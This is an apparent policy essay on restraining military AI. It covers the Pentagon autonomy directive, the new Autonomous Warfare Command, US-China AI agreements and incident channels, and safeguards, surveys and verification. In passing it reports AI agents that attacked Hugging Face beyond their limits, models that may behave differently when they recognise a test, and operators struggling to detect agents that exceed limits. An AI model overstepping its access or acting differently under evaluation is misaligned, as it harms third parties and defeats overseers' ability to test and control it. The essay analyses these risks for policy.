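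The evidence is best for the rules at sea, because collisions were common enough to count. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile without authorization, so nobody can tell how many such launches, if any, the two-person rule has prevented. New rules for AI will be easier to judge if they cover frequent, minor encounters as well as the catastrophes people fear most.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

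The main American rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before units receive them. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That phrase doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Defences against sudden missile attacks don't need the senior review if an operator supervises them, and the deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber operations. Because it applies to weapons, it also doesn't cover software that writes intelligence reports or drafts plans, even though the Chinese ship incident began with that kind of software.

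In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The lawyers thought the update could signal a major change in policy. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for a modest revision and says the more basic problem is that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. An officer who can call a system "supervised" or "semi-autonomous" may be able to avoid the review the directive requires.

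NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting manual in April 2026 without announcing it. The manual says that a person initiates the action in current systems, but it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that faster warfare and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That is consistent with the manual, which presents AI-initiated action as a future possibility.

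### A new command for autonomous weapons

The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, matters here because whoever trains a force decides which cautious steps its crews learn, though the command is not itself a measure of restraint. The Pentagon already has 11 combatant commands, and it last created one in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component under the new command.

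*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable in a memo of 30 November. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin limited operations by 1 October. The services also receive instructions on creating career fields for robotics. These career fields could help restraint a lot, because specialists who spend years with these systems will know their faults better than a crew that borrows a drone for one exercise. A single headquarters could also impose the same tests and rules on every service.

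But the mission Vincent quotes is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means using cheap drones to destroy expensive weapons. If promotion depends on numbers and speed, a service culture will form around them, as it did around bombing in Trenchard's air force. Creating a new combatant command normally requires a law, and Congress could attach conditions to it. According to the memo, this step is likely to cause a delay, but Hegseth can delegate the authority he already has.

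### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only the final decision, not the satellites, warning software and planning tools that shape what a leader believes when making it. A president who has ten minutes and a screen that shows an attack with "high confidence" is in control under the statement, though he may have little real choice. In July 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but left out a proposal to bar AI from nuclear targeting.

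Trump and Xi went further at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to the Americans. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as saying that the two leaders want people involved in any military decision AI makes and no autonomy "for major military actions". The Chinese state news agency quoted Xi only as wanting AI to remain under human control. Nobody has defined a major action. If the term means starting a war, the agreement changes nothing that either force does today, but if it includes sinking a ship, the agreement conflicts with automatic defences that both navies would want to keep. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

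The United States and China have also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints both governments' September statements, which are nearly identical, but the American one uses "super intelligence" for AI. The two governments also created a regular dialogue on AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent wants to use it to compare how they test advanced models before release.

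The channel would add a step between discovering an attack and responding to it. Suppose Chinese engineers find an American AI agent inside a power company's network. Without a channel, they have to guess whether Washington sent it. With one, they can ask, or an American official may already have warned them. This has to go right at several points:

1. **The company finds out and tells its government.** Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that each country first needs a domestic system that obliges AI companies to report serious incidents. Even then the news may come late. By OpenAI's own account in August, its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face from 11 July, and the company worked out only on 20 July that they were probably responsible.
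2. **The incident is serious enough to report.** Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A high threshold leaves out the smaller incidents on which officials could practise. A low one would bury them in notices.
3. **The right person answers.** The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks who will sit at each end. Triolo suggests technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wants anything that touches nuclear command to reach the leaders quickly, so the staff would need a rehearsed way to wake them.
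4. **The other side believes the message.** A government can describe a deliberate attack as a runaway agent.

The last point is the hardest to fix. Regular use would help, because officials who have exchanged many routine, accurate notices have some basis for judging the next one. The naval meetings after 1972 gave officers a similar record. Triolo also thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information, and armed forces will be much less willing than companies to admit what went wrong. The experts' examples mostly concern civilian agents and networks. An incident involving a faulty military drone may well still be handled through the defence ministries' own phone lines, which Beijing has cut off before in periods of tension.

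### Safeguards inside a headquarters

A military can adopt some safeguards without other countries' agreement. The report on the Chinese ship nearly led to a boarding because nobody could see that a chatbot had written it. Labeling such reports as AI-written would change how the next reader treats them, and linking to the original evidence would let that reader check them. The Pentagon already has a similar rule for software, which took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified, have a person approve changes to safety-critical functions, and record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Intelligence staffs could copy this rule almost word for word. Labels will lose their effect once nearly every report carries one, but links to the evidence will remain useful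 to readers with clearance to open them.

Keeping exercise data away from live systems became a standard lesson after the false alarm of 1979. Language models require more than separate screens, because a chatbot that searches a headquarters' files may find an invented report of a missile launch from last spring's exercise and present it as a real event. The word "exercise" often appears only at the top of the document, and search software may pass the model a paragraph from the middle. Staff therefore need to put a machine-readable label on every paragraph, or keep the exercise files in a separate store and delete it afterwards. Officers will resist this if it makes training less realistic.

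CSET recommends treating decision aids much as armed forces treat aircraft or weapons. Commanders would set the times, places and conditions in which staff may use a tool. Operators whose work involves lethal force would have to pass an examination, and whole units would be certified regularly. In each unit, a "responsible AI officer" would record faults and mistakes and report them upwards, as a flight-safety officer does with near-accidents. But a model update can make a certificate out of date, so a short test after each update would help more than a thorough annual one. The responsible officer also needs a superior who won't punish a unit for reporting many faults, or units will soon stop reporting most of them.

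Testing a model for escalatory advice adds a step before the staff receives it. Testers can easily miss rare advice, since they need about 300 runs to be fairly sure of seeing something a model recommends once in a hundred runs. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Somebody also has to decide how much escalation is too much, a political question that a testing laboratory has no authority to settle. The testing now falls more heavily on the government, because NSPM-11 orders officials to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A company's own restrictions might have blocked some requests before an officer saw an answer.

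The simplest measure is a planned pause before a step that nobody can undo, such as boarding a foreign ship or bombing a second country. Waiting alone does no good, so the procedure has to name someone outside the planning team, specify which original evidence that person must read, and give them the power to stop the operation. Kennedy's decision not to bomb the missile site in Cuba shows what a pause can do, but he was the president, and a major on a night shift will find it much harder to delay a general's operation.

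### The case for speed

Delay has also led to deaths. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing thirty-seven sailors. The crew did not shoot back, and the ship's automatic gun, which might have stopped the missiles, was on standby. Fourteen months later the Vincennes shot down an airliner in the same waters, so captains had reason to fear both waiting too long and firing on the wrong target.

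Slowness can also weaken deterrence. If an enemy expects a government to spend two days checking its evidence, it may try to seize an island in one day. A navy that switches off automatic fire while its rival leaves it on may also accept a risk and gain nothing, and the rival can deny having the advantage. Hegseth made the general argument when he announced the new command: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it."

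This argument is strong for defence against incoming missiles, where a person often can't decide in time and the automated response destroys only the missile. It is weaker for strikes. Suppose a force plans 1,000 strikes and 20 of the targets are wrong. A pause that catches half of these errors but lets one in twenty of the real targets escape would prevent 10 wrongful strikes and lose 49 real targets. The pause isn't worth it if the targets are trucks and a mistake destroys an empty shed, but it almost certainly is if a mistake could kill a hundred schoolchildren or sink a nuclear power's ship. The length of the pause should therefore depend on the worst plausible error, which a staff can often judge beforehand from the kind of target.

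A force that checks its sources, isolates its exercises and examines its operators protects itself from its own mistakes, whatever its rival does. Only limits that give up a real advantage, such as keeping armed drones away from a coast, depend on the rival doing the same.

Israel's decision in October 1973 shows how hard it can be to choose whether to strike first. Hours before the Egyptian and Syrian attack, Prime Minister Golda Meir knew war was coming but refused her chief of staff's request to strike first. She believed the United States would not help Israel if it started the war. Israel suffered heavy losses in the early fighting, but American aircraft were flying in weapons about a week later.

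### What practitioners think

*AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, is the best recent evidence on professional opinion. It is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, which 111 people completed between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government.

| Proposed limit on AI | Share in favour |
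|---|---|
| Only people decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous control of nuclear command systems | 89% |
| No autonomous military action that could trigger escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of an operation | 65% |
| No lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |

A limit on AI in mass surveillance, which is not in the table, had the least support, at 52 per cent. Almost everyone wants a person to decide on nuclear use, which no government has proposed to automate. Only a little over half would require human authorisation for all lethal force, the area armed forces are automating fastest.

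In the survey, 62 per cent of respondents ranked decisions that outpace human command among the top three risks of military AI, more than chose any other risk. Fifty-nine per cent named speed of response as a weakness in the country's defences against AI threats. These answers are consistent if people want fast defences and slow attacks, but the survey didn't ask that directly. Fifty-four per cent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 per cent expected it to lower the risk. When asked whether operators could detect an AI agent that exceeded its limits and restore safe behaviour, 48 per cent said it depends entirely on implementation, and 26 per cent thought it difficult or impossible.

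Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks and sent 350 invitations, so the figures don't represent American officials in general. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the work. The survey closed before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and respondents might answer the question about control differently now.

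### Can anyone verify a limit on military AI?

For years, American and Russian inspectors counted each other's missiles and warheads. They could do this because missiles are large, and a hundred of them are difficult to hide. Limits on a weapon's software are harder to inspect. A drone programmed to require permission before firing may look exactly like one that isn't, and an operator can change the software after the inspectors leave.

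Governments could verify part of this with a digital fingerprint, a short number that a computer calculates from a program and that changes if anyone alters the program. A navy could give its rival the fingerprint of the version it tested without revealing the program. After an incident, investigators could check the software on the ship against that fingerprint. They would still need to be sure they were examining the computer that controls the weapon, and few navies would let a rival near it. A fingerprint also doesn't show how the program behaves. To learn that, the rival would need to see test results or run its own tests, and either would reveal where the system fails.

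Limits on hardware are easier to check than limits on software. An agreement to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed aircraft and submarines would let inspectors look for a cockpit or crew's quarters instead of reading code. Russia would have to give up Poseidon, its nuclear-armed underwater drone, so the idea has little chance at present. Nuclear command is nearly impossible to inspect, because each side keeps it secret so that the other can't disable it. The main reason to believe the Lima statement is that neither leader wants a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

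Rules about visible behaviour do not need inspectors. Under the 1972 agreement, each crew could see and film whether the other ship kept its distance. A similar rule might require uncrewed boats and aircraft to stay 500 metres from any crewed ship and to carry a signal that identifies them as uncrewed. A ship's captain could use radar to check the distance without knowing what software the uncrewed craft was running. The captain would not know whether an order or a fault had caused a breach, but the craft's owner would be responsible either way. Three breaches in a month would be a good reason to demand that the uncrewed fleet stay in port until the problem was fixed.
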